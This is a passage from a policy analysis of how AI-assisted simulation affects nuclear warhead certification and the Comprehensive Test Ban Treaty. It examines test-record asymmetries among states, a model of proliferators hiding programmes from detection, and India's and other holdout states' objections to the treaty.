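Specialists were arguing about certification long before AI became part of it. Mark Schneider, who wants the United States to test again, compares stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without flight tests. Miller quotes this comparison and replies that almost all modern aeroplanes fly as designed on their first flight. Those first flights usually succeed because manufacturers build on a long record of similar aircraft, and manufacturers still fly a new aircraft before selling it. Miller's reply works well for refurbished warheads, but Schneider's comparison becomes more apt the newer the design is.

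Schneider's view that reliability is declining has support among specialists. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* argues that the moratorium is eroding the basis for certification, partly because today's weapons have physically changed. Miller replies that the laboratories can measure many effects of ageing directly or in smaller experiments. In every case so far, they have judged the added risk minimal and concluded that a nuclear test would not reduce it much further. Neither argument depends on AI, though the sceptics could object that an AI model trained on the old tests describes weapons as they were when tested.

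AI matters more to the peer review behind each certification. Reviewers can follow a conventional simulation step by step, at least in principle. Lin observes that people generally cannot understand the internal workings of advanced machine-learning systems, so a reviewer may be able to check whether a model has been right before, but not why. Richard Town, who leads the fusion science programme at Livermore, sees an advantage in the new tools because they give scientists "new methods to measure our uncertainties". Both could be right, but there is a danger of treating a well-presented estimate of uncertainty as a measured one.

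Schneider also claims that certification has become "a quasi-political exercise" and that the laboratories have a vested interest in stewardship. Miller rejects this, but the charge would be harder to answer if certification relied on a model whose workings reviewers could not follow.

Lin suggests that governments favour lower-risk uses of AI, such as those that leave time for human review, have clear criteria for evaluation and can be isolated if they fail. Warhead research meets most of these conditions, since nobody has to act on a simulation within minutes and a wrong result can be kept on the laboratory's computers. The exception is clear criteria for evaluation, which become harder to set the further a design is from those that were tested.

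Participants in a Washington roundtable on 10 February 2026 took a similarly relaxed view of AI in nuclear research and development. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion among more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. They sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear systems into eight groups and thought that research and development "may be less risky", while support for decisions about using nuclear weapons could present "extreme risks" because it might help to automate a catastrophe.

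The ranking makes sense if the danger is accidental or hasty nuclear war. It does not measure the effect on the test ban, which the summary of the eight groups does not discuss. A tool that helped a laboratory certify a novel warhead would pose little risk of accidental launch but could still weaken the restraint the treaty was meant to impose.

The participants thought AI was especially well suited to areas of nuclear weapons research with a lot of accumulated data, such as simulations of nuclear explosions. But these simulations are predictions rather than measurements. The federation also proposed a special testing and assurance regime for AI in nuclear-related systems. For a model that forecasts the performance of untested warheads, such a regime would lack the same explosive test data as the model.

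## Do states with long test records gain more from AI than newcomers?

Laboratories can check a model of a warhead's performance only against the tests they have, and some nuclear-armed states have far more than others. The table shows the number of explosive tests by each state, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| State | Explosive tests | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
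| United States | 1,030 | 1945 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 715 | 1949 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1960 | 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 1952 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1964 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1974 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | 1998 |
| Israel | none acknowledged | – | – |

The United States and the Soviet Union conducted 85 per cent of the 2,056 tests. The American figure rises to 1,054 if it includes 24 tests held jointly with Britain. Several explosions set off together count as one test, so India's six explosions count as three tests. Israel has never announced a test, but independent experts have strong evidence that a flash seen over the South Atlantic in 1979 was an Israeli one. No government has officially said so.

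Britain and China have conducted the same number of nuclear tests but do not have the same access to data. Britain conducted all its underground tests jointly with the United States, and the two countries still exchange information about weapon design. China has no publicly known partner of that kind.

### Why AI might widen the gap

Suppose two engineering firms each train a model to predict how bridges behave. One has measurements from 1,000 bridges and the other from 45, and each holds back a fifth of its records to check the model. If the first firm checks 200 bridges and finds every prediction right, it can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than about 1.5 per cent of similar bridges. The second firm can check only nine bridges, so even if every prediction is right, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 28 per cent.

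These figures come from finding the failure rate *f* at which (1 − *f*)ⁿ equals 0.05, where *n* is the number of bridges checked. A firm with three bridges could spare only one to check, and it would learn almost nothing from a single success. Having the same computer and software as its rival would not help, because it lacks measurements. The rule works only for bridges like those on record, so even the larger firm learns little about a radically new type.

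Several arms control specialists think the United States is better placed than Russia and China to simulate nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* argues that Russia and China ran fewer tests and measured them less well, which makes it harder for them to match American simulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, considers it almost certain that American weapons scientists understand the physics better than their Russian and Chinese counterparts. Erath (2023), in *No Good Reason for Nuclear Testing, Part 2*, also cites significant American advantages in computing and subcritical experiments.

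All three were arguing against a return to American testing, so a large American lead helped their case. None of them measured Russian or Chinese simulation. It seems safe to accept that the lead exists, but its size is uncertain.

The advantage of a long test record is probably smaller than the test counts suggest. Kulacki, who follows East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, points out in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* (2025) that each successive test yields less useful information than the one before. If information followed the square-root rule that applies to sampling error, the 23 to 1 American lead in tests over China would give the United States a little under five times China's precision. It would have about 1.2 times Russia's, a difference that hardly matters. The real relationship is certainly messier, but this estimate suggests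 that AI would do more to separate the heavy testers from everyone else than from each other.

Methods for learning from sparse data could also help states with short test records. Ahrens and colleagues wanted research into such methods for the American laboratories, but a state with 45 tests needs them more than a state with 1,030, and much of the research is civilian and public.

### Why AI might help newcomers more

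The argument that newcomers gain more is about expertise rather than data. A weapons programme needs specialists, and many of their skills are tacit, meaning that people learn them through practice and cannot fully write them down. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect language models to replace some of this scarce expertise. Companies train general-purpose models to be good at all of science and engineering because customers pay for that, so a state seeking nuclear weapons can benefit even if nobody builds a model for weapons work. Powerful computing and precise manufacturing are also becoming easier to obtain.

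The political scientists Allison and Herzog add that established nuclear powers will benefit from the same tools. Newcomers could still gain more, because an extra adviser matters most to a state that has few. Some Chinese experts share the concern that AI may lower the threshold for proliferation, according to Saalman's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026).

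A language model trained on published science cannot supply classified test results. It could help a newcomer more with a first, simple weapon than with the compact, powerful warheads that the test ban was meant to restrain.

### A model of the race to hide and detect

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model to study whether AI will make it easier to hide a weapons programme. Their index is a proliferator's ability to hide a secret programme, *P*, minus the world's ability to detect one, *D*. They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index begins at −30, with detection well ahead.

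The ability to hide grows along an S-shaped curve:

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

Here *t* is time in years and *g* is the growth rate. The curve starts at 20, climbs quickly and flattens towards 120. Detection improves in jumps, because governments have usually upgraded it after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the ordinary case, detection gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In a "moonshot", governments invest early and detection gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six.

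The authors combine these two paths for detection with three speeds of AI progress to make six scenarios. "Limited AI" doubles the ability to hide about every three years at first, "Disruptive AI" every 25 months and "Transformative AI" every seven months. They assume that states attempt a secret programme at a rate of 5 per cent a year, based on roughly ten technically advanced states with a 0.5 per cent chance each, and that the chance of detecting an attempt never falls below 10 per cent.

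They then added an assumption they call opportunism and reran the scenarios. Under this assumption, more states are tempted to try once hiders are far enough ahead, and the rate of attempts can quadruple. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
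| Limited | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

A moonshot nearly removes the risk if AI progress is slow, halves it if progress is at the middle speed, and hardly changes it if progress is very fast and there is no opportunism.

When hiders are more than a few points ahead, detection falls to about its 10 per cent minimum, so each year of their lead adds on average about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, undetected attempts. At the middle speed they take the lead after about 4.4 years, which leaves 5.6 years and about 0.25 undetected attempts. This is close to the published figure of 0.26, which corresponds to a 23 per cent chance of at least one. With very fast AI the hiders take the lead after about 13 months, and the moonshot delays this by only four months.

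The model's assumptions ensure that the hiders eventually win in every scenario, because the ability to hide rises towards 120 while detection never gets above 82. AI only changes when they win. Even with slow AI and a moonshot, the formulas put the hiders ahead about four months after the ten-year period ends, unless governments upgrade detection again. The near-zero risk in the table is largely due to that cut-off.

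The starting values of 50 and 20 are also illustrative. Allison and Herzog chose them to reflect a general view that detection currently has the advantage, and did not derive them from measurements. They present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast, and leave out the alliances, rivalries and domestic politics that lead states to seek weapons. They report that their results hold as long as detection starts ahead, and that the outcome is most sensitive to how strongly opportunism raises the number of attempts.

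One of their sensitivity results looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the expected number of undetected attempts in the fast-AI cases. In their formula, that change reduces the number by only about 6 per cent, because the share of attempts that escape detection falls from 90 to 85 per cent. This weakens their advice that raising the minimum is among the most effective things governments can do.

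Their main policy recommendation is to improve detection early. They find that when AI is advancing quickly, upgrading detection two years sooner reduces risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade does. They propose a joint initiative of governments, inspectors and technology companies, with prizes for new inspection tools and faster ways to put those tools to use. If AI advances very fast, they would rely more on controlling the technology and reducing the reasons to want a bomb. Their suggestions include export controls that cover models anyone can download, and security guarantees for states that feel threatened.

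The model covers how a state hides a programme. It has no variable for test data or weapon quality, so it cannot show whether a state with 1,000 tests gains more from AI than a state with three. Allison and Herzog do suggest that simulation could help proliferators avoid detectable test explosions. The world would then lose a warning sign, though the proliferators would still be uncertain about their untested designs.

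### Why states struggle to absorb new technology

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, expects new technologies to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper divides the spread of a technology into four stages: a state gets access to it, puts it to use, fits it into its existing programme, and faces the reaction of other states. Efforts can fail at each stage, through lack of tacit knowledge, poor management or weak motivation, or because opponents respond with export controls and sabotage.

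Montgomery tests this on a case where technology should have spread easily. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took plans for uranium enrichment equipment from a European company and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and did not come with the expertise of the people who drew them up. By one estimate, Pakistan needed six years to get a working design, while simpler home-grown designs took an average of two. Khan complained that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the trained people to use what he sold them. Because his customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies could track the shipments and eventually shut the network down.

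Montgomery therefore regards the Khan affair as a success for non-proliferation. North Korea fits this view less well because it chose a better design and soon learned to make the parts itself, though its first nuclear test did not depend on Khan's help. Montgomery thinks AI will first help those trying to detect programmes, for instance by sorting through satellite images, though some early trials missed known risks.

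Allison and Herzog answer that Montgomery's cases involved specialised hardware, whereas AI is a general tool that people everywhere already use, so a state would not have to build the skills from nothing. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone force. They also think AI can pass on tacit knowledge, the barrier Montgomery emphasises.

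The comparison with drones is weaker than it looks, because a pilot who crashes a cheap drone can try again the same afternoon, while a weapons designer under the test ban never sees the finished weapon work. It is unclear whether AI can pass on practical skill without such feedback. Allison and Herzog are more convincing when they say that AI spreads faster than specialised equipment, and the Khan affair is only one case from before modern AI.

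Discussing 3D printing, Montgomery concludes that the greater danger is existing nuclear powers improving their arsenals, because they have the organisations to exploit the technology. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a laboratory that already has experienced designers, computer codes and test data can put a new tool to work much sooner than one that must create all of these.

### China as the middle case

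China has conducted only 45 nuclear tests, but it is advancing rapidly in AI and expanding its arsenal. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 620 warheads, roughly 5% of the 12,187 that SIPRI (2026) counts worldwide. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which the Federation of American Scientists calls increasingly plausible.

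Kristensen and colleagues link the growth in warhead numbers to new missile silos, submarines and supplies of bomb material. The growth is not evidence of progress in simulation, because building more warheads of tested types requires factories and material rather than better predictions.

They judge that China would probably need further explosive tests for significantly different designs, though it might avoid testing by using simpler designs based on tested ones, supported by advanced simulation and subcritical experiments. If it wanted a low-yield weapon, which the Pentagon thinks it is probably seeking, it could adapt an existing warhead, as the United States did with the W76-2. American panels described much the same limits for all experienced nuclear powers, but China's record of 45 tests gives it fewer designs to start from.

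Kulacki is less sure that China needs to test. He writes that both countries may now be advanced enough to develop reliable new warheads without explosive tests. He gives no evidence for this, and it is in tension with his main argument that China has the most to gain from testing. Just Security, an American law and policy site, takes nearly the opposite view, contending that Russia and China lack comparable equipment for non-explosive work and still rely largely on Cold War data.

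No public assessment settles this question, because China publishes so little. In Saalman's survey, the American examples include the weapons laboratories' use of OpenAI models, while the Chinese examples of AI in simulation and modelling involve satellites. This difference reflects what the two governments disclose, and China's weapons designers may well be using AI in undisclosed ways.

An alleged Chinese test in June 2020 might offer a clue. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of a secret explosive test on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless. The CTBTO confirmed two small seismic events near the Lop Nur test site but could not determine their cause, and the Norwegian monitoring group NORSAR could not rule out an earthquake. According to *China’s Covert Test May Signal a Shift in Beijing’s Nuclear Posture* (2026),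 a brief from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, CNN then reported that American agencies thought the test was meant to develop next-generation weapons.

Washington has published no further evidence for the accusation, and the episode is too uncertain to support any conclusion about China's simulation capacity. If the accusation is true, China's designers risked exposure in 2020, which suggests that simulation had not given them enough confidence. FDD lists low-yield tactical weapons as a possible aim and says Beijing has not produced them before, but Kristensen and colleagues report that China probably already has a lower-yield warhead.

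### What an unequal gain would do to the bargain

Under the test ban, every state was to stop testing, whatever its record. The heavy testers gave up little, because by then they were learning less from each explosion, while states with short records gave up more. Kulacki describes a 2002 talk at a weapons institute in Beijing, where a scientist with a key role in China's tests told colleagues that the two superpowers wanted the treaty to lock in their advantage and had no moral or environmental motives.

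If AI lets laboratories learn more from old tests, the gap in advanced warheads between states with long and short test records will grow rather than stay at its 1996 size, even if no state tests. Some states with short records might see this as a new unfairness that they never agreed to, and testing would be their quickest way to catch up. The Stimson Center names China and North Korea as states that would benefit from further testing. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted in The Week's *Should the US resume nuclear testing?*, says the "asymmetry in test data" already annoys officials in Beijing.

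The effect on the heavy testers would be the reverse. The more AI adds to the value of their old data, the more they stand to lose if others start testing, and the better the ban serves them. Erath, like Pifer, makes this case to an American audience. It may persuade senators to ratify the treaty, but it is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government, whose ratification the treaty also needs.

If newcomers gained more, AI would weaken the ban in a different way, because more states might acquire simple weapons without a test for the monitoring network to detect. But simple weapons never required a test, so this would mainly be a problem for the inspectors who track bomb material. For advanced warheads, the evidence suggests that states with long test records gain more.

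The United States has made a test ban easier for its allies to accept by offering France technical help in 1995 and sharing design information with Britain. It could hardly do the same for China or India without spreading the knowledge it wants to contain. The states that have tested most could instead promise not to use their advantage to develop new kinds of weapon, as Hans Bethe urged in 1997. American policy goes in the opposite direction. Ahrens and colleagues expected the outcomes of a sustained AI programme to include "outpacing competitor-nation programs".

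## What do the states that have kept out of the treaty say about simulation?

States that had conducted few nuclear tests were calling the treaty an unequal bargain while it was still being negotiated. India made this criticism most forcefully and gave computer simulation as one of its reasons for refusing to sign. The other holdout states, whose missing ratifications keep the treaty from entering into force, have given many reasons, only some of which involve simulation.

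An objection like India's may be a government's reason for staying out of the treaty or just a justification. It is a reason if the government would probably have joined had the other states resolved the objection. Governments seldom admit that an objection is only a justification, but their demands in the negotiations and their behaviour afterwards offer some clues.

### India's argument in 1996

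Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador in Geneva, told the Conference on Disarmament on 20 June 1996 that India could not subscribe to the draft treaty. She said it banned only explosions and left loopholes for the nuclear-weapon states to keep refining their arsenals "at their test sites and in their laboratories". She added that some states, by which she meant France and China, had gone on testing during the talks and defended this partly as a way to gather data for computer simulation.

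Ghose gave the technical argument in full two months later, in a speech printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996). She named three technologies that the treaty would still allow: subcritical experiments, advanced simulation based on extensive data from past explosions, and weapons research with lasers. She said these would lead to "fourth-generation nuclear weapons", more advanced than any then in service, even without another explosion.

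She argued that the nuclear powers had agreed to give up test explosions once they had other tools. Banning underground tests in 1996 would therefore restrain them about as little as banning atmospheric tests had in 1963, when they already knew how to test underground. She also recalled that they had insisted for years that they could not keep their weapons safe and reliable without testing, and she took their sudden willingness to stop as proof that this had never been true. In her view, a treaty meant to end development should have "fossilized the technology of nuclear weapons".

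*India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) shows that in 1994 Indian diplomats cared mainly about the size of test the treaty would allow, how long it would last and whether verification would treat every state alike. They began to demand limits on laboratory work only after May 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without setting a date for disarmament. In June 1995 India proposed a ban on "any release of nuclear energy" from the materials in a weapon, which Mistry reads as an attempt to cover subcritical experiments. The proposed ban would not have covered computer simulation, which releases no nuclear energy.

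By January 1996 India was telling the conference that it did not want the new treaty to drive testing into laboratories, as the 1963 treaty had driven it underground. India wanted to delete the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover laboratory tests and simulation, according to *The scope of CTBT*, a guide to the dispute in the Indian magazine Outlook. India accepted that such a ban would be harder to check. In 1993 it had called for an "effective and verifiable" treaty, but in March 1996 it argued that the limits of verification technology should not hold back the treaty's aims. Mistry adds that India had few negotiators, who chose to focus on scope.

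The states outside the treaty did win a concession in its preamble, which expresses the hope of constraining the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons. That wording largely reflects Indian statements of March 1996. Several non-aligned states and the chairman of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, settled for the preamble because a binding version in the main articles would have raised doubts about verification and compliance. Thirteen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, then asked for stronger wording, that the treaty "should end" such improvement. The United States, Britain and France refused.

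### India's other objections

Ghose said India's strongest objection was to the rule on entry into force, not to the treaty's scope. Eight days after she announced that India would not sign, a new draft required 44 named states, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Indian officials saw this as an attempt to push a sovereign country into a treaty it had rejected, and feared it could lead to sanctions. They proposed that ratification by any 65 states should be enough. India's envoy to the United Nations, Prakash Shah, later said that India would have let the treaty go forward if the rule had not been included.

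Domestic politics hardened the position too. Mistry describes how campaigning before the May 1996 election made the treaty unpopular, and how the weak coalition that followed gained support by resisting it. In March 1996 India had told the conference that it did not think nuclear weapons essential to its security. By June, Ghose was citing the weapon programmes of "countries around us", meaning China and Pakistan, and refusing any restraint on India's own capability while other states kept their arsenals. In July the foreign minister, I. K. Gujral, told parliament that Jawaharlal Nehru had called for a halt to testing in 1954 and that India had consistently sought a treaty that would end the qualitative development of nuclear weapons, according to the Lok Sabha's *India's position with regard to Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (1996).

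India was probably sincere about the laboratory argument, since it pressed it for more than a year though this did it some diplomatic harm, but it is hard to believe the argument was decisive. Even if the nuclear powers had agreed to stop subcritical experiments, India would still have faced two rivals with weapon programmes and a treaty without a timetable for disarmament.

### How other governments replied

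John Holum, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered the criticism on 1 August. His speech is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996). He said that nobody could verify a limit on non-explosive experiments, let alone on mathematical calculations. He promised that without nuclear testing, American stockpile stewardship would not provide the means "to build new types of nuclear weapons". He also objected to delaying one step until every other step was possible, saying that on that principle states would still be allowed to test in the atmosphere.

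*India and the CTBT negotiations*, an Indian participant's account from NIAS, reports that Holum said privately that the American aim was to constrain Russia and China. If so, Washington believed, contrary to Ghose, that a ban on explosions would have a real effect on experienced nuclear powers. It may also have believed that the effect would fall mostly on other countries.

Some critics questioned India's motives. RFE/RL (1996) reported that Stephen Ledogar, the American negotiator, called India insincere and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option. ADST (2016), which published Ledogar's recollections, describes India's demands as unreasonable. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, accused India of hypocrisy because it had always said it would accept only global measures that also bound the nuclear powers, and was now rejecting one.

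Some governments shared India's criticism but accepted the treaty anyway, as the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996) records. Mexico conceded that states would be able to test weapons by other means, so the treaty would only hinder improvements to those weapons. It said it would trust the nuclear powers to respect the treaty's spirit. Colombia complained that the text contained no undertaking to avoid "more sophisticated computer simulations", but said it was ready to sign a ban. Cuba called the draft another partial test ban and did not oppose it.

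These governments had no nuclear weapons to protect, so they gave up little by accepting the treaty. But they show that a state could agree with Ghose about laboratories and still think a ban on explosions worth having. That argument alone therefore doesn't explain India's refusal, which also rested on its security concerns and its objection to the entry-into-force rule.

### What AI adds to India's case

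Thirty years later, the record supports half of Ghose's forecast. The nuclear powers have kept improving their weapons, and France has done so with data from the tests she complained about. But no state has publicly fielded a weapon that would count as fourth-generation.

AI strengthens the part of Ghose's argument that came true. She objected specifically to simulation that used "extensive data relating to previous explosive testing", which is close to what the American laboratories now hope to do with machine learning. This favours states with long test records, so a diplomat making her case today would have a better argument about fairness than she had.

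AI does less for her prediction of wholly new types, because laboratories have no past tests of such designs to check a model against.

AI also makes India's proposed remedy less practical. In 1996 few institutions owned computers powerful enough for serious warhead simulation, and even then Holum thought a ban on calculations would be impossible to verify. Weapons laboratories now run commercial AI models alongside their own codes. An inspector would have to read secret software to tell a warhead calculation from a fusion energy calculation, and no nuclear power would permit that.

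Holum's promise that stewardship would not lead to new types of nuclear weapon has held up less well than his point about verification. The W93 submarine warhead may not break that promise, because officials say its nuclear design follows tested ones. But an Indian critic could fairly ask whether any American official would make the same promise today.

### The tests of May 1998

On 11 May 1998, India carried out the first of that month's two rounds of nuclear tests. In a statement that day, published by the Press Information Bureau, the government said the explosions had provided a "valuable database" for designing weapons. It said they would also carry Indian scientists "towards a sound computer simulation capability", which subcritical experiments might support if necessary.

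The same statement repeated India's support for a truly comprehensive agreement that would ban subcritical experiments as well as explosions. India was therefore reserving the right to use methods that it still wanted to ban for everyone. Business Standard's *The Provocation, If You Like, Was Our Security* (1998) reports that a journalist at the press briefing asked whether India was going against its own principles, since computer simulation had been one of its main criticisms of the treaty. The official replied only that the tests would help Indian scientists move towards that capability.

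Two days later India exploded two more devices. The Embassy of India's *India conducts nuclear tests* (1998) says they were meant to generate "additional data for improved computer simulation of designs". On 17 May the atomic energy department and the defence research organisation jointly announced that the series had "significantly enhanced our capability in computer simulation of new designs" (DAE and DRDO, 1998). Ghose had warned in 1996 that states would collect data from explosions and then carry on by computer, as India now announced it was doing.

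India's position was arguably consistent. Ghose had asked all states to give up laboratory development, and they had refused. A country that still expected its rivals to improve their weapons by simulation had grounds for acquiring the same ability. On this reading, simulation mattered more in 1998, when it gave India a reason to test, than in 1996, when it was only one of several reasons not to sign.

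But India's attitude to the treaty also changed, although the text had not. In September 1996 India had told the United Nations that it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later". On the day of its first 1998 tests it offered to consider some of the treaty's undertakings, and that September the prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told the United Nations that India would not delay entry into force beyond September 1999. The treaty still allowed simulation and subcritical experiments, so India's new willingness suggests that this gap had troubled it less than its own position under the ban.

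India has still not signed. The US Senate's rejection of the treaty in October 1999 removed much of the pressure to do so.

### The Santhanam dispute

The reliability of a claim to have enough data depends on the tests that supplied them. The 1998 series included one thermonuclear device, a type of weapon far more powerful than a simple atomic bomb.

The Government of India reported in *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, a paper laid before parliament, that the test results had matched its scientists' expectations. According to a statement recorded by the Parliament of India (1998), the test series was the minimum necessary and had led to "the removal of doubts".

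In August 2009, K. Santhanam, a retired defence scientist who had taken part in India's tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had released much less energy than the government claimed. Foreign experts had suspected as much, but Medcalf noted in *India testing the heavy waters?* (2009) that no participant had said so before. Santhanam concluded that India should not sign the treaty and should test again until it had a thermonuclear weapon that worked.

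The government rejected the claim at once. R. Chidambaram, its principal scientific adviser, said that anyone who questioned the yield was obliged to produce scientific evidence (Varadarajan 2009, *'Fizzle' claim for thermonuclear test refuted*). On 2 September Anil Kakodkar, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that India did not need any more tests because it had "enough data" and a "comprehensive simulation capability" (interview in Rediff 2009). The national security adviser also said that testing was unnecessary, and called for a "full-fledged discussion on the CTBT" (Arms Control Association, *India's NSA*).

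Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Chidambaram and Kakodkar had held senior posts in the atomic energy programme when it designed the device. Santhanam came from a different organisation and opposed the treaty. SIPRI observed that the dispute coincided with Indian nervousness about American pressure to sign. Santhanam cited seismic measurements and expert opinion without specifying them, and the government kept its own measurements secret, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute on that evidence.

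The dispute matters for simulation whichever side was right. If the device fell short, designers learned that a prediction was wrong, which may help them correct the code, but they would have no successful test of the corrected design. If the device worked, they had one success, which is a weak basis for confidence in different designs. A machine-learning model could not resolve the doubt, since it would have to be trained on whichever yield figure the laboratory supplied.

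If Kakodkar is right that a country with so few tests could rely on simulation for thermonuclear weapons, the ban does little to restrain any state that has carried out a test or two. But the American scientific panel of 2012 found that states without much test experience could have little confidence in advanced weapons. Santhanam's conclusion that India needed another test fits that finding better than Kakodkar's assurance does, even if Santhanam was wrong about the yield.

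India has not tested since 1998. Kazi (2014) presents India's nuclear agreement with the United States, which opened up civilian nuclear trade, as a further sign that India supports the test ban in principle. A new test would put that trade at risk, so the moratorium does not prove that Indian scientists trust their simulations.

*Beyond Arms Control*, a 2026 monograph from the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, cites the moratorium in arguing that India is a responsible power that could promote new norms. It lists AI in command and control among the new sources of instability, whereas Ghose's concern was about laboratories. Indian diplomats usually describe their commitment as a voluntary moratorium on nuclear explosive testing, a phrase that, like the treaty, does not cover laboratory work.

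### Pakistan

Pakistan made a similar but milder complaint about laboratories. Akram told the conference on 1 August 1996 that the treaty would "ban only nuclear explosions and not all nuclear tests" and could allow some qualitative development. Neither that speech nor Pakistan's formal statement two weeks later mentioned computers.

Pakistan did offer a compromise in its formal statement. It conceded that a ban on all testing would be difficult to verify, and suggested that states instead make a categorical promise not to carry out tests that could lead to new or improved weapons. Such a promise would have restricted the purpose of the work but not the tools. With AI, it would also work better than a ban on simulation, because other governments could compare it with a state's announced warhead programmes without inspecting its software, although they still could not check secret programmes.

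Pakistan accepted the draft without this promise, so scope was not its reason for staying out. It voted for the treaty at the United Nations but did not sign because, as Akram had explained, the security interests of the eight states thought capable of testing were "interlocking", so if one kept the right to test, the others would too. Pakistan therefore strongly supported the entry-into-force rule that India resented most. According to Mistry, officials in Islamabad did debate signing without India.

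The statement also warned that a nuclear explosion by another state would justify withdrawal from the treaty. Pakistan held its own tests within weeks of India's in 1998, and it openly tied its position on the treaty to India's. Its case is the simplest of the eight, because its objection to laboratory work was not its reason for staying out or, for the most part, its justification.

### North Korea

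North Korea, which never signed the treaty, has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017 but has made no enforceable commitment to stop. In April 2018 the ruling party announced a halt to nuclear tests and said the country had completed its weapons through steps that included subcritical tests. At the end of 2019 Kim Jong Un said the country no longer felt bound by the halt.

In that announcement, North Korea used a claim about laboratory work to explain why explosions were no longer necessary, much as Kakodkar had in India. It did not offer the claim as an objection to the treaty. Outsiders cannot check the claim. Six tests are a short record, and a government entering talks with the United States had good reason to present a pause as a sign of strength.

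North Korea has usually justified its tests as a response to American hostility, and in 2022 it declared its nuclear status irreversible. A treaty that banned simulation as well as explosions would have appealed to it even less, so simulation looks irrelevant to its decision to stay out of the treaty.

### China, Egypt, Iran and Israel

These four states all signed the treaty in 1996 but have not ratified it. Any objection they had to its scope did not stop them from signing, so such an objection would be a weak explanation for decades of delay in ratifying.

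For a time, China came closest to wanting a wider ban. According to the Acronym Institute, it first proposed to prohibit any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy" because it feared that it lacked the technology for the very small explosions that Washington and London favoured. Like India, China was worried about technical inequality, but its worry concerned low-yield tests. It dropped the phrase once the other nuclear powers had come to support a zero-yield ban, and on 1 August 1996 its ambassador, Sha Zukang, presented the change as one of many concessions.

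China fought mainly over inspections. Sha argued that countries with advanced spying technology could use it to harass weaker ones, and won a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection. In its final statement, China also regretted that the treaty did not mention agreements against using nuclear weapons first. Neither this statement nor Sha's speech mentioned simulation or subcritical experiments. Beijing has since supported the treaty in public, but its legislature has not ratified it. During the Obama years, SIPRI expected China to ratify after the United States did, or even before. Waiting for the United States explains China's delay better than any doubts about laboratory work.

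Egypt was blunter about scope, telling the committee in August 1996 that it had entered the talks on the understanding that the treaty would ban "all forms of nuclear testing", and that it had got "only another partial test-ban treaty". It did not single out simulation. Egypt also complained about how the treaty handled disarmament, inspections and Africa's share of seats on the executive council, but still judged that it would improve international security. Its delay in ratifying has more to do with Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt's criticism of scope may be sincere, but a wider ban would not have resolved its complaint about Israel.

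Iran's delegation complained that the limited scope put the treaty's comprehensive nature in question, but none of the changes it said would allow it to support the text concerned scope. Iran wanted firmer language on a timetable for disarmament, a smaller role for national intelligence in triggering inspections, and Israel's removal from the regional group that included Iran. It said that small changes of this kind would be enough for consensus. It did not mention simulation, so simulation was not a reason for withholding its support.

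Iran's statement warned that the majority in the US Congress opposed the treaty and that the nuclear powers might never ratify it. The Senate rejected the treaty three years later.

Israel raised no objection about laboratories in the committee's report. The report lists it among forty states that supported the text, though none was fully satisfied with it, and Israel later co-sponsored the resolution that adopted the treaty. Its one working paper on the committee's list for 1996 was about inspection technology. Israeli officials have since linked ratification to the readiness of the inspection system, Israel's standing in the treaty's regional group and conditions in the Middle East. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly argue in public about how it maintains them, and its silence on simulation is little evidence of what its scientists do.

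### Russia since 2023

Russia's objection is different because it had already ratified the treaty. Early in the talks it wanted to keep the option of low-yield explosions, but it accepted the final text in 1996. It withdrew its ratification in November 2023. CENJOWS reports that the stated aim was to mirror the United States, which had signed but never ratified, and that officials promised to respect the ban unless the United States tested first.

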